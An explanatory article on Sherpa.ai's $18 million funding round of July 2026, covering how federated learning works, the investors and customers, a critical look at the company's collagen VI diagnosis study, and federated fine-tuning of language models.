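# Sherpa.ai's $18 million funding round of July 2026 and its federated-learning technology

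## How federated learning trains a model without pooling the data

Sherpa.ai is a Spanish AI company from the Bilbao area. In July 2026 it raised $18 million to develop its platform for companies and governments and to expand abroad, and the Silicon Valley venture firm Forgepoint Capital joined as the new investor, according to Tech.eu's *Sherpa.ai raises $18M to support data-sovereign AI development* (2026). The platform uses federated learning, in which several organisations train one shared AI model while each keeps its own records on its own machines.

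### Models, parameters and gradients

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in data, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the transactions in a bank account, and produces a prediction. Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions good.

A model with one parameter shows how the search works. Suppose it predicts how many days a patient will spend in hospital by multiplying a severity score by a parameter w. With w at 0.3, the model predicts 3 days for a patient who scores 10, but the patient stays for 5. If the training program measures error as the square of the difference between the predicted and actual stays, the error is 4. The program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. The gradient is −40, so raising w slightly reduces the error. The program raises w by a small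 fraction of the gradient's size. If that fraction is one thousandth, w goes from 0.3 to 0.34, the prediction becomes 3.4 days and the error drops to 2.56.

Real models work the same way but have far more parameters, and the program computes a gradient for each one. A small image-recognition network may have a million or two, and large language models have billions. The program usually goes through the records in small batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, so 600 records in batches of ten give 60 adjustments. One pass over all the data is called an epoch. Training usually takes several epochs, but after too many passes over a small dataset, a model begins to fit the quirks of those records and gets worse on new ones.

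### One round, step by step

In ordinary training all of this happens in one place. Federated learning divides the work between the nodes, which are the organisations that hold the data, and an aggregator, a central server that holds none of it. The European Union (2025) guide *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* breaks the cycle into steps much like these:

1. The aggregator sends every node a copy of the current model. At the outset this is either an untrained model or one that has already learned from other data.
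2. Each node trains its copy on its own records, for one epoch or several.
3. Each node sends back a model update, meaning the new parameter values or the change from the old ones. The records stay where they are.
4. The aggregator combines the updates into one new model.
5. The aggregator sends the new model to the nodes and the next round begins. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds, or once the model performs well enough.

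Sherpa.ai's own researchers acknowledge in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) that keeping the records local does not by itself prove that they are private, because an update can carry information about the records behind it.

Combining the updates takes a rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced together with the name "federated learning". It is an average weighted by how many records each node holds. Suppose there are K nodes, and node k holds n_k of the n records in total and returns the value w_k for some parameter. The new value of that parameter is

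w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

If three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, the aggregator weights those values by each hospital's share of the records: 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44, whereas a plain average would be about 0.37. The aggregator repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model. Because every record counts equally, hospitals with more records have more influence, and the shared model will tend to suit the largest hospital best.

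Two networks can make equally good predictions with quite different parameter values, so averaging their parameters may produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The aggregator therefore begins each round by sending every participant the same model.

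Federated training is mathematically equivalent to pooled training when each node computes one gradient over all its records and takes one step between exchanges. The weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that a program with all the data would take. But each step then requires a full exchange of messages, and training needs hundreds or thousands of steps. FedAvg needs fewer exchanges because each node takes many steps between them. Those extra local steps cause most of the differences between federated and pooled training.

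### Why uneven data make the local models drift

The extra training steps do little harm if each node's records resemble a random sample of the whole, but they rarely do. Hospitals differ in the patients they see and in how their staff record information, and one bank may hold most of the fraud cases. Such uneven data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Training on each node fits its copy of the model to its own records, so the copies drift further apart the longer they train separately.

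Averaging does not necessarily undo the drift. Suppose two banks have equal numbers of records and train a model with one parameter, w. The first bank's error is w², which is smallest at w = 0, and the second's is 3(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1. Training on both sets of records together would give w = 0.75, which is nearer the second bank's value because its error rises three times as steeply. But if each bank trains until its own error is smallest, they return 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. Another round gives the same result, because both banks start from 0.5 and return 0 and 1 again.

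McMahan and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation, with images of handwritten digits divided among 100 nodes. They first shuffled the images so that every node had a fair mix. The one-step method needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, and FedAvg with five local epochs and batches of ten images needed 20. Then they sorted the images by digit, so that most nodes saw only two of the ten digits. FedAvg with the same settings took 229 rounds, compared with 483 for the one-step method. When each node treated all its images as a single batch, FedAvg took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as the one-step method.

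Unevenness does not always hurt training, though. The same team split Shakespeare's plays by speaking role among 1,146 nodes and trained a model to predict the next character. It reached the target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the text was shuffled evenly among the nodes. The researchers conjecture that the larger roles had enough lines to make long local training worthwhile. But on this text, too, a very large number of local epochs could make training stall or go backwards. The damage therefore depends on how the data differ and how long the nodes train between exchanges, and a federated accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing both.

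### Horizontal and vertical federated learning

The method described so far is horizontal federated learning, in which the nodes hold the same kinds of data about different people. In a typical example from Sherpa.ai's researchers, given in *The Sherpa.ai Blind Vertical Federated Learning Paradigm* (2025), a group of hospitals trains a cancer detector on chest X-rays, and each hospital has its own patients.

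In vertical federated learning, the nodes hold different facts about the same people. For example, most residents of a city might be customers of both a local bank and an online retailer. The bank has data on their income and spending, while the retailer has data on what they browse and buy.

FedAvg cannot average parameters in the vertical case, because the bank's parameter for income has no counterpart at the retailer. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual alternative. The organisations first use cryptographic methods to identify the customers they share without revealing the others. Each then runs its own part of the model on those customers and sends the intermediate numbers to whichever party knows the outcomes, such as who defaulted on a loan. That party calculates the error and returns gradients, and the exchange repeats for each batch.

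After horizontal training, every node has a complete copy of the model and can use it alone. Vertical training leaves each organisation with only its own part of the model, so the organisations have to cooperate again for every new prediction.

### What to compare a federated model with

A federated model's accuracy means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the accuracy of two alternatives. In pooled training, which papers usually call "centralized", they gather all the records in one place and train a model on them. In single-site training, each node trains a model on only its own records. The gap between federated and pooled training is the accuracy lost by keeping the data apart, and the gap between federated and single-site training is the accuracy the nodes gain by joining in.

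Some evidence on the usual size of both gaps comes from medicine. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Diniz and colleagues (2026), which covered 160 articles and 8,149 head-to-head comparisons between pooled training and decentralised training, including federated learning. Pooled training did better in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy, which depend on where the model draws the line between yes and no. It did better in 51% of comparisons on measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk. These percentages don't reflect how large the differences were. Where both approaches were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

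Decentralised models beat single-site models much more consistently, winning 83% of the time on accuracy and 86% on precision, which is the share of a model's positive calls that are correct. Where the local model had fallen short of clinical usefulness, the median gains ran from 7.6 to 27 points. Those cases were selected because the local model was poor, so a hospital that already has plenty of data should not expect gains as large.

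A federated model can be compared with one trained on pooled data or with one trained at a single institution. Which comparison matters more depends on what an organisation could otherwise do. Garcia-Dias and colleagues argue that pooling is often unlawful or barred by contract, so the realistic alternative to a federated study is a single institution working alone. This is a fair point about hospitals, but an organisation that could pool its data with some legal effort still needs the pooled comparison to know what it would give up by not pooling.

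### From phones to laboratories and hospitals

Google researchers designed FedAvg for phones, which hold text and photos that are very useful for improving keyboard suggestions and photo apps, much of it private. Communication was the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at a megabyte per second or less, and would take part only while charging and on free wi-fi, for a few rounds a day. Extra computation on the phone added little burden by comparison, so FedAvg takes many local steps in each round. In their largest experiment, they grouped 10 million public social-media posts by author to simulate more than 500,000 phones. FedAvg reached the target accuracy for next-word prediction in 35 rounds, compared with 820 for the one-step method.

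Companies soon applied the idea to small groups of organisations. Liu and colleagues mention that WeBank, a bank in Shenzhen, used vertical federated learning with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. When the nodes are organisations, there are fewer of them and each has far more data and computing power, so the practical problems are different.

Some of the largest recent work is in American government laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes federated training across Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the three laboratories of the US nuclear-security agency. The teams first tested it by training language models of up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers, divided evenly among the sites. They have since moved the system to classified machines and used it to train models on proprietary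 data. One copy of the largest model is about 130 gigabytes, and the machines that combine the sites' copies at first had trouble holding them in memory.

A separate project linked four US Department of Energy supercomputers to fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on examples of chemical tasks. The researchers deliberately made the data uneven by giving each site different tasks, such as reaction chemistry at one and the prediction of chemical properties at another. After eight rounds, the shared model had a lower test error than any site's own model. Data split this way would favour a shared model, however, because no site had seen every task.

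Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran 50 rounds between one site in Britain and one in Thailand, using synthetic chest X-rays, to test whether their platform worked across borders. A typical round lasted a little over 12 minutes. The Thai machine trained for nearly all of that time, while the British one finished in about two minutes and then waited. Sending the updates took almost no time, since the nodes trained only the last part of the network and exchanged tens of kilobytes. The aggregator's own work took six seconds. Kotevska and colleagues also had delays on the supercomputers, where waiting in each machine's job queue could take longer than the training.

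Health care has produced many papers on federated learning but few working systems. In a review by Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Garcia-Dias and colleagues, only ten of 107 health-care studies reported a real deployment across clinical sites. The German radiology network RACOON has its software in all 38 of the country's university hospitals, but its published federated training used only six of them and 582 lung scans. The clear exception is FeTS, which trained a model to outline tumours on 6,314 cases from 71 sites.

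## The July 2026 round and the company that raised it

Sherpa.ai sells federated learning to companies and public bodies, while most federated-learning projects in health care have stayed in research papers. On 6 July 2026 the company announced $18 million (about €16 million) of new investment, more than its previous two rounds combined. The last of those rounds closed more than five years earlier, when the company was still moving away from its original product, a digital assistant for Spanish speakers.

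### The investors

The new investor, Forgepoint Capital, is a cybersecurity venture firm in San Mateo, California. According to F4 Fund's *Forgepoint Capital*, a profile compiled by software, the firm manages about $1 billion and usually invests $5 million to $50 million in a company. The profile links the Sherpa.ai deal to the firm's international arm, which invests in Europe, Latin America and Israel. The Spanish bank Banco Santander is that arm's anchor investor, a large early backer that helps a fund attract others.

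Tech.eu reported that existing investors Mundi Ventures, Ekarpen, Allegra Holdings and SETT also took part. Mundi, a Madrid venture firm, has backed Sherpa.ai since 2016. SETT, the Sociedad Española para la Transformación Tecnológica, is a Spanish state-owned company that buys stakes in technology businesses.

Accounts differ on whether SETT was already a shareholder. Handley (2026) wrote in *Sherpa.ai quiere construir una IA segura desde España* that SETT's entry makes the Spanish state a part-owner, which implies that it had no stake before. The EIC Scaling Club, a network of European technology companies funded by the European Innovation Council, described Forgepoint as joining existing shareholders that included SETT. That fits Tech.eu's version but does not independently confirm it, because Tech.eu helps run the club and Sherpa.ai is a member.

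HRNxt (2021) named two firms, Mundi and Ekarpen, and two individuals as investors in Sherpa.ai's previous round, in March 2021. It did not name SETT or Allegra. If they were already shareholders before the July 2026 round, they probably bought in between the two rounds, and the company has raised more than the total of its publicly reported rounds.

SETT can make investments of this size. A week before the Sherpa.ai announcement, the Spanish cabinet authorised it to invest €19.1 million, more than the whole Sherpa.ai round, in another AI company, Substrate (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno invierte 19 millones de euros en la empresa española Substrate*, 2026). SETT and Forgepoint had also invested in the same company before. Henault's *Multiverse Computing* (2025) lists SETT and Forgepoint's international arm among the investors in a €189 million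 round for Multiverse Computing, which works on making large language models more practical to run.

### Did Forgepoint lead the round?

A lead investor usually examines the business most closely and negotiates the price and terms that the other investors accept. The claim that Forgepoint led this round comes from one garbled phrase. The Next Web's *Spain’s Sherpa.ai raises $18M for AI that never touches your data* describes the round as "led into by" Forgepoint in its summary, but reports in the body that the firm joined the round. The Next Web credited the news to Tech.eu, which called Forgepoint a new investor and named no lead.

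F4 Fund's profile lists Forgepoint's international arm as the lead investor in two security companies' rounds, Hackuity's $19 million in September 2026 and Hadrian's $40 million in October, but only as a "new investor" in Sherpa.ai. This also suggests that Forgepoint did not lead the Sherpa.ai round, but the evidence is weak because F4 Fund, too, relied on Tech.eu for that entry. Forgepoint clearly took part, but there is no good reason to call it the lead.

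### Price, stakes and revenue

Tech.eu, the EIC Scaling Club, The Next Web and Handley give the total raised and the investors' names, but not the company's valuation or revenue, the type of round, or the amount each investor put in.

Without a valuation, the $18 million is little guide to how highly the investors rate the business. If they had agreed that Sherpa.ai was worth $42 million before the investment, it would be worth $60 million afterwards, and their $18 million would buy 30% of it. If they had agreed on $162 million, the same money would buy 10%. Forgepoint's contribution is also uncertain. An investment at the bottom of its usual range would be a little over a quarter of the round, but nothing published shows that it kept to that range.

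The company earns its revenue from subscriptions, with fees that depend on the level of service and the number of users, according to a company profile by the EIC Scaling Club. The reports of the round do not include figures an investor would want, such as how many customers pay, how much they pay and how many renew.

### What the money is for

According to the EIC Scaling Club, Sherpa.ai plans to use the money to develop and deploy its platform faster, add features, expand abroad, work more with large companies and public institutions, and increase its presence in highly regulated sectors. Tech.eu added that the new features would arrive during the year and would include some for public bodies. Neither says how the company will divide the money among these aims or which countries it will enter first.

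The company is also developing applications for large language models and for multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work on parts of a task. This is a broader goal than training a fraud detector or a diagnostic model across a few institutions. A large language model has far more parameters for the nodes to train and exchange, and customers need software to run the model as well as train it. According to Tech.eu, the platform includes tools to train, deploy and operate models.

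### The customers

Sherpa.ai named six organisations with which it had signed contracts:

- Indra, a Spanish defence and technology group
- the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency
- Centogene, a genomics company
- Laboral Kutxa, a Basque cooperative bank, which Tech.eu lists under its older name, Caja Laboral
- Unicaja, another Spanish bank
- Prosegur, a Spanish security company

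Tech.eu reported that the contracts came "in recent months". The reports of the round do not give the scope, start date or value of any contract, so each could range from a three-month trial in one department to a licence for a whole bank. Handley mentioned fraud detection at banks and the prediction of industrial faults as possible uses of the technology, but did not connect either to a named customer.

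The NIH is the most prominent name on the list and the hardest to interpret, because an agreement with it could be a purchase, a research collaboration or both. The Next Web took its presence there as evidence that a European privacy company can sell to a US federal agency. But the NIH has also worked with Sherpa.ai and University College London on a study of rare-disease diagnosis, and VentureBeat counted an NIH scientist, Carsten Bönnemann, as part of the company's team.

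Before these six, Spanish public health services used an early version of the platform during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict demand and capacity in emergency rooms, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by Zerotech Blog (2021). In 2022 the company agreed with Telefónica Tech, the digital-services arm of Spain's largest telecoms company, to offer federated learning across the country. According to the EIC Scaling Club's profile, that partnership laid the groundwork for work on early disease diagnosis and fraud detection. Neither the health services nor Telefónica Tech is among the six, but that list covers only recent contracts, so they may still be using the platform.

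### From voice assistant to federated learning

Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, who is still chief executive, founded the company in Bilbao in 2012. *Sherpa raises €5.8m series-A from Alma Mundi* (Goria, 2016) describes its first product as a personal-assistant app that used people's location and personal information to suggest news, restaurants and films. The app collected the kind of data that the company's current product is designed to leave with its owners.

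Under a 2015 agreement, Samsung pre-installed Sherpa's app on all the smartphones it sold in Spain, and Sherpa hoped to extend the arrangement to other Spanish-speaking countries. In 2016 the company raised money to hire staff, add English and Portuguese, and expand into Latin America. By 2019 the assistant had passed 5 million users. That year Sherpa recruited Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri, the assistant Apple had bought and built into the iPhone.

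The EIC Scaling Club says Sherpa.ai changed direction because Apple and Amazon began adding Spanish to their own assistants, and it could not keep up with them in the long run. This is plausible, since a phone maker can build its assistant into every device, whereas Sherpa.ai had to negotiate for a place on other companies' phones. But the explanation also flatters Sherpa.ai, and the club promotes its members. Figures for how many people kept using the app after 2019 would help test the explanation, but the club's profile gives only the peak.

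The change was gradual. When Sherpa.ai raised money in March 2021, Uribe-Etxebarria planned to build the federated-learning platform alongside the existing assistant and search services. HRNxt's report from the same month still listed a "white-label" assistant, which other companies could offer under their own brands. According to the profile and Handley's article, the company has since concentrated on business software for privacy and distributed training.

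After the pivot, the company needed a different kind of customer. An assistant can gain users one at a time, each useful to the company straight away, whereas a federated-learning platform is most useful when several organisations train together, and each will want its lawyers and security staff to approve the arrangement. The senior advisers reflect both periods. Gruber and Joanna Hoffman, a former Apple marketing executive who joined in 2020, became known for their work in consumer technology, while Thomas Kalil worked on science and technology policy at the White House.

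### Funding to date

Sherpa.ai has announced at least four investment rounds. Two of them, each for $8.5 million, are easy to confuse. Tech.eu's *Mundi Ventures* page, which collects its stories about the investor, dates the first to January 2019, when Sherpa.ai was still a voice-assistant startup. The second, in March 2021, paid for the move into federated learning.

| Date | Amount | Investors named |
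|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | €5.8 million | Alma Mundi Ventures (lead), several wealthy individuals |
| January 2019 | $8.5 million (€7.3 million) | Alma Mundi Ventures |
| March 2021 | $8.5 million (€7.1 million) | Mundi Ventures, Ekarpen, Marcelo Gigliani, Alex Cruz |
| July 2026 | $18 million (about €16 million) | Forgepoint Capital, Mundi Ventures, Ekarpen, Allegra Holdings, SETT |

Mundi Ventures was formerly called Alma Mundi Ventures, so the same firm has invested in all four rounds. Gigliani was a managing partner at the investment firm Apax Digital, and HRNxt described Cruz as the chairman of British Airways.

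The four rounds add up to about €36 million, and a €1.4 million grant from the European Innovation Council brings the total to nearly €38 million. Tech.eu's *Sherpa.ai*, an entry in the outlet's funding database, gives €14.5 million because it leaves out the 2016 and 2026 rounds. Even the higher total may be too low if SETT or Allegra invested between 2021 and 2026.

The company raised about €13 million of the total before it turned to federated learning. The two later rounds raised the remaining €23 million or so, and some of the 2021 money went to the assistant and search services. The new round is therefore at least two-thirds of the investment the company is known to have raised for its current business.

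It is also unclear how Sherpa.ai funded itself between the last two rounds. Spread over the 64 months from March 2021 to July 2026, €7.1 million comes to about €110,000 a month, which is little for a company with a research team, a commercial product and customers in several industries. Subscription fees, grants, savings from earlier rounds or unreported investment presumably made up the difference. If most of it came from fees, the business was healthy before Forgepoint invested, but the public record would look the same if the company had relied on grants and shareholders' support. Tech.eu's database, which classifies companies only by the timing of their funding, still lists Sherpa.ai as "dormant".

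The labels on Sherpa.ai's earlier rounds don't show which series the July 2026 round belongs to. A "series A" is normally a startup's first substantial round from venture firms, with series B and C following as the business grows. But three of Sherpa.ai's earlier rounds have been called series A. Goria used the term for the 2016 round, and Tech.eu's database lists both the 2019 and 2021 rounds under the same label.

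### A deal in public transport

Sherpa.ai expanded into public transport on 31 August 2026, eight weeks after announcing the round. It signed an agreement with Kentkart, a Turkish supplier of ticketing systems, to introduce AI-based fare-setting, according to El Español's *Sherpa y Kentkart firman un acuerdo para llevar la tarificación inteligente* (2026). The deal combines Sherpa.ai's federated learning with Kentkart's platform for account-based ticketing and bank-card payments.

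In account-based ticketing, a passenger's card or phone only identifies the account. A central system records the journeys and calculates the fare, so it can apply a daily cap or a discount without the passenger having to choose the right ticket in advance. The records show where and when people travel, which makes them useful for predicting demand but also sensitive. Transport operators in different cities could, in principle, use horizontal federated learning to train a shared demand model without exchanging passengers' journey records.

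## Diagnosing a rare muscle disease across two institutions

Sherpa.ai's work with the NIH led to a study of collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare inherited muscle diseases. Researchers at the company, the NIH and University College London (UCL) released the study in December 2025. They trained a model to identify the kind of genetic fault behind the disease from microscope images of patients' skin cells. In *Training Together, Diagnosing Better*, a conference poster about the study, Brull, Aguti and colleagues report that the shared model scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while models trained at one institution scored 0.56 to 0.75.

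The project took longer than the company expected. Sherpa.ai announced its agreement with the NIH two months after its 2022 alliance with Telefónica and promised results "in the coming months" (*The US Department of Health (NIH), signs an agreement with Sherpa.ai*).

### The disease and its scattered data

Cells release collagen VI, a protein that becomes part of the mesh supporting muscle fibres. When the protein is faulty, muscles weaken. IRSJD's *The use of artificial intelligence improves the diagnosis*, from a research institute near Barcelona, describes the congenital form of the disease as appearing at birth or in the first months of life. Doctors can manage the symptoms and try to prevent complications, but according to ENMC's *Collagen VI fundamental insights and preclinical innovations*, a report on an expert workshop, researchers still don't fully understand how defects in the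 mesh damage muscle cells.

Three genes carry the instructions for collagen VI, and mutations in them can spoil the protein in several ways. The study covers three:

- **Exon skipping.** A cell assembles the instructions for a protein from separate stretches of a gene, called exons. Some mutations make it leave one out, so the protein chain is too short.
- **Glycine substitution.** Collagen chains wind tightly around each other only if every third building block is glycine, the smallest one. In these patients a larger building block replaces a glycine.
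- **Pseudoexon insertion.** A mutation in a stretch that the cell normally discards makes it keep part of that stretch, which adds an extra piece to the chain.

All 15 people in the pseudoexon group have the same mutation. Genetic tests that read only exons usually miss it because it lies outside them. An image that suggested this mutation could help doctors decide where to look. The researchers also hope the model will help interpret genetic changes whose effects are unknown and measure whether an experimental treatment repairs the mesh.

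Few hospitals see enough of these patients to train a model. The NIH, a leading centre for the disease, contributed samples from 68 patients, and UCL contributed samples from 14. Other patients' samples are spread over many hospitals and countries, each with its own rules on sharing medical data.

### From skin sample to classifier

Skin cells called fibroblasts also make collagen VI, so the researchers could study the protein without taking muscle samples. They grew fibroblasts from skin biopsies, gave them vitamin C for several days, and added antibodies that make collagen VI glow under a microscope. Some images came from confocal microscopes, which can combine sharp pictures taken at different depths, and others came from simpler wide-field microscopes.

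The collection had 331 images from 90 people, including eight healthy controls.

| Group | NIH images | UCL images |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 84 | 7 |
| Exon skipping | 71 | 11 |
| Glycine substitution | 94 | 5 |
| Pseudoexon insertion | 51 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 31 |

Many of the images show cells from the same people. One healthy volunteer supplied 39 of the 84 NIH control images, and another supplied all seven from UCL.

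A few hundred images are too few to train a large image network from scratch, so the researchers used one already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. They kept its parameters fixed and used it as a feature extractor, which converts each microscope image into a list of numbers describing its shapes and textures. A small classifier then learns to sort those lists into the four groups. To give it more examples, the team added rotated, flipped and brightened copies of the training images.

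Only the small classifier went through federated averaging. The researchers set aside 20 NIH images and four UCL images for testing, which left 280 and 27 for training. The NIH's parameters therefore had about 91% of the weight in every average. With only two nodes, each can work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the average.

### The scores and the 24 test images

The researchers measured performance with the F1-score, which combines two kinds of success. For each group, precision is the share of the images the model puts in the group that really belong there, and recall is the share of the group's images that the model finds. The F1-score is

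F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a group has six test images, and the model assigns five images to it, four of them correctly. Precision is 4/5, or 0.80, recall is 4/6, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.73. A model cannot get a high F1 by finding every case while raising many false alarms, or by naming only the most obvious cases. The team calculated F1 for each of the four groups and took a plain average, so a small group counted as much as a large one.

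The federated model averaged 0.820 over ten training runs, compared with 0.747 for the model trained only on NIH images and 0.582 for the one trained only on UCL images.

With 24 images in the test set, one image changes accuracy by about four percentage points and F1 by a similar amount. The federated model's lead over the NIH model therefore amounts to fewer than two images. Even if it corrected two of the NIH model's mistakes and made no new ones, the difference could easily be chance. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, so both would favour the federated model a quarter of the time. The lead is therefore weak evidence that the NIH gained anything.

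The researchers found that the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions at the NIH hardly changed after federated training, and they describe the main benefit to the NIH as greater robustness.

The evidence that UCL gained is better. The federated model beat the UCL model by about six images, and if the two were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the federated model only once in 64 times. But UCL would have had more than two-thirds of that improvement without federated learning if the NIH had simply sent over its finished model, which scored 0.165 higher than UCL's own despite never having trained on a UCL image.

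The spread of scores across the ten runs shows how much the result depends on chance during training. Every run used the same 24 test images, so the spread cannot show how the score would change with different patients. For a model that gets 20 of 24 images right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 64% to 93%.

Even that interval is too narrow if several images come from one person, because the model is likely to get them right or wrong together. The published methods also include no step to keep each person's images entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This matters most for UCL's controls, because all seven images came from one volunteer. The UCL test set held only four images, so at least three control images were used in training, and any control image in the test set came from the same person. The model could have recognised that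 person's cells, or the microscope settings, rather than healthy collagen. The researchers report that UCL's improvement was especially clear for control images.

The team could have learned more from the same data by cross-validation, which means training several times and holding back a different part of the data for testing each time. They did this in experiments on NIH images alone. If they had also done it for the federated model, keeping each person's images together, they could have tested on all 331 images.

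### The comparisons

The study also reports a more impressive-looking result, which did not come from federated learning. On NIH images, the team's model scored 0.94 and an older model 0.69. The team had trained its model on NIH images, whereas the older one was trained on images made elsewhere, so the gap may mostly reflect how much worse such models do on images from other laboratories. Models can do well on images from the laboratory that trained them, as IRSJD also reported of a Barcelona team's classifier for the same disease. This is a good reason to train on data from several places.

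The study doesn't compare this result with that of a model trained on the pooled data, so readers can't tell whether 0.82 is about the best these images allow or whether averaging reduced accuracy.

Sherpa.ai's researchers had included that comparison a month earlier in *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues, 2025), which divided a public collection of children's chest X-rays among five simulated hospitals. All five authors also worked on the collagen study. Pooled and federated training both reached an F1-score of 0.917 on a test set of 496 images, compared with an average of 0.580 for hospitals training alone. This is much firmer evidence that the company's averaging loses little accuracy, at least on that task.

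The single-hospital score, however, depends heavily on how the researchers divided the X-rays, which they deliberately did very unevenly. In their published example, one hospital had 1,033 normal X-rays and one with pneumonia, and another had 53 normal and one with pneumonia. Neither hospital could have learned to recognise pneumonia from its own X-rays, so almost any form of cooperation would have produced a large gain.

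### Where the training ran

Sherpa.ai tells customers on its *Healthcare & Life Sciences* page that the collagen study used data from the NIH and UCL "all without transferring sensitive data". When the company announced the NIH agreement, Uribe-Etxebarria also said that no patient data leaves the hospital.

The published methods suggest instead that the experiments ran on a single computer. The researchers write that they conducted all of them on "a machine" with a four-core desktop processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, and they mention no second computer or connection between Maryland and London. The pneumonia paper, which says its hospitals were simulated, has an almost identical sentence that lists a newer processor.

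Researchers who train between real sites usually have more to report. Garcia-Dias and colleagues list a cloud server and a different graphics processor in each country, and describe how an outside contractor reviewed the installation at the Thai hospital. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) is another example with only two centres, which trained a model to outline organs on children's radiotherapy scans. It reports that one pass over the data took 168 seconds at one centre and 82 at the other, and that communication took up less than 3% of the training time.

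The collagen team most likely put both sets of images on one computer and simulated the two nodes there. The sentence about the machine could carelessly describe equipment that only one partner used, but nothing in the methods supports that reading. If the team did simulate the nodes, at least one institution's images left that institution before training began.

A simulation would not change the scores, because FedAvg does the same arithmetic wherever the nodes are. It would not be unusual either, as *Real-world federated learning in radiology* notes that most research in the field relies on simulation. But a simulation cannot show that Sherpa.ai's platform works through two institutions' firewalls, or that it spared them the legal work of sharing images. It would also make the missing pooled comparison harder to explain, since all the images would already have been in one place.

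Outsiders cannot check the findings because neither the images nor the code is public. Sherpa.ai also has a direct interest in the result, since it helped fund the study and employs five of the poster's 12 authors, including Uribe-Etxebarria.

### What more hospitals and patients change

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) describes a much larger study from Brazil. It used the records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals to predict which patients would die. The models used 22 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and blood counts. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

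They also measured uncertainty, which the collagen study left out. For each hospital, they drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the original, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recalculated the federated model's lead each time. The middle 95% of those results is a confidence interval for the lead. If it includes zero, the test does not clearly show that the hospital benefited.

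The average gain depended on the kind of model:

| Model | Average gain in AUC over single-hospital training |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.002 |
| Small neural network | 0.060 |
| Random forest (a collection of decision trees) | 0.053 |

Logistic regression probably gained so little because it has only about two dozen parameters here, which even a modest hospital can estimate from its own patients. The neural network, which has hundreds, gained the most on average but was also the least reliable. At one hospital its AUC fell by 0.088, with an interval entirely below zero.

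Small hospitals gained most, with the clear improvements concentrated in those with fewer than 500 patients. For most of the 21 hospitals, the interval included zero. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.368 with the random forest, but its test set had only about 17 patients and the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. The collagen study's set of 24 images is similarly small, and its lead over the NIH model is far smaller than 0.368.

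The same pattern appears in heart surgery. *Exploring the limits of localization* covers predictions of kidney injury after 43,926 operations at 23 hospitals. Models that drew on several hospitals did better than local ones, and the hospitals with the fewest cases improved most. UCL's large gain and the NIH's doubtful one fit this pattern.

With enough centres, researchers can also measure a small gain fairly precisely. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure* (2026) compares all three kinds of training across 25 centres. The average AUC was 0.845 for centres working alone and 0.872 for both federated and pooled training. The gain of 0.027 had a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.036, and 24 of the 25 centres improved. The centre that didn't improve already had the best model when working alone. Unlike plain FedAvg, the method adapted the shared model to each centre,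 so the result doesn't show that simple averaging would have matched pooled training.

The collagen researchers acknowledge that their dataset was small, that two sites gave it little variety, and that differences in equipment and in the mix of cases made training harder. They hope to recruit groups in France, Italy and Japan, collect more images at each site, and perhaps add muscle scans, clinical records and genetic data. New centres would be at least as useful for testing as for training. The team could keep one centre's patients out of training and use their images to test whether the model works in a new laboratory, which a hospital outside the project would need to know before using it.

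## Fine-tuning language models on data that stays in place

The two nodes in the collagen study trained only a small classifier. In May 2026 Sherpa.ai published a larger test of its platform, on language models with up to 9 billion parameters. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned nine openly available models to answer medical exam questions and judge the tone of financial text. They compared federated, pooled and single-site training in 96 combinations of model, method and test. Federated training beat single-site training in all 96 and usually came within a few percentage points of pooled training.

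### Why the nodes don't send the whole model

FedAvg sends every trained parameter from the aggregator to each node and back in every round. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 8 billion parameters. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one copy takes up 29.92 GB at four bytes per parameter. Sending the model to five nodes and back would transfer about 299 GB per round. On a 100-megabit connection, sending one copy would take roughly 40 minutes.

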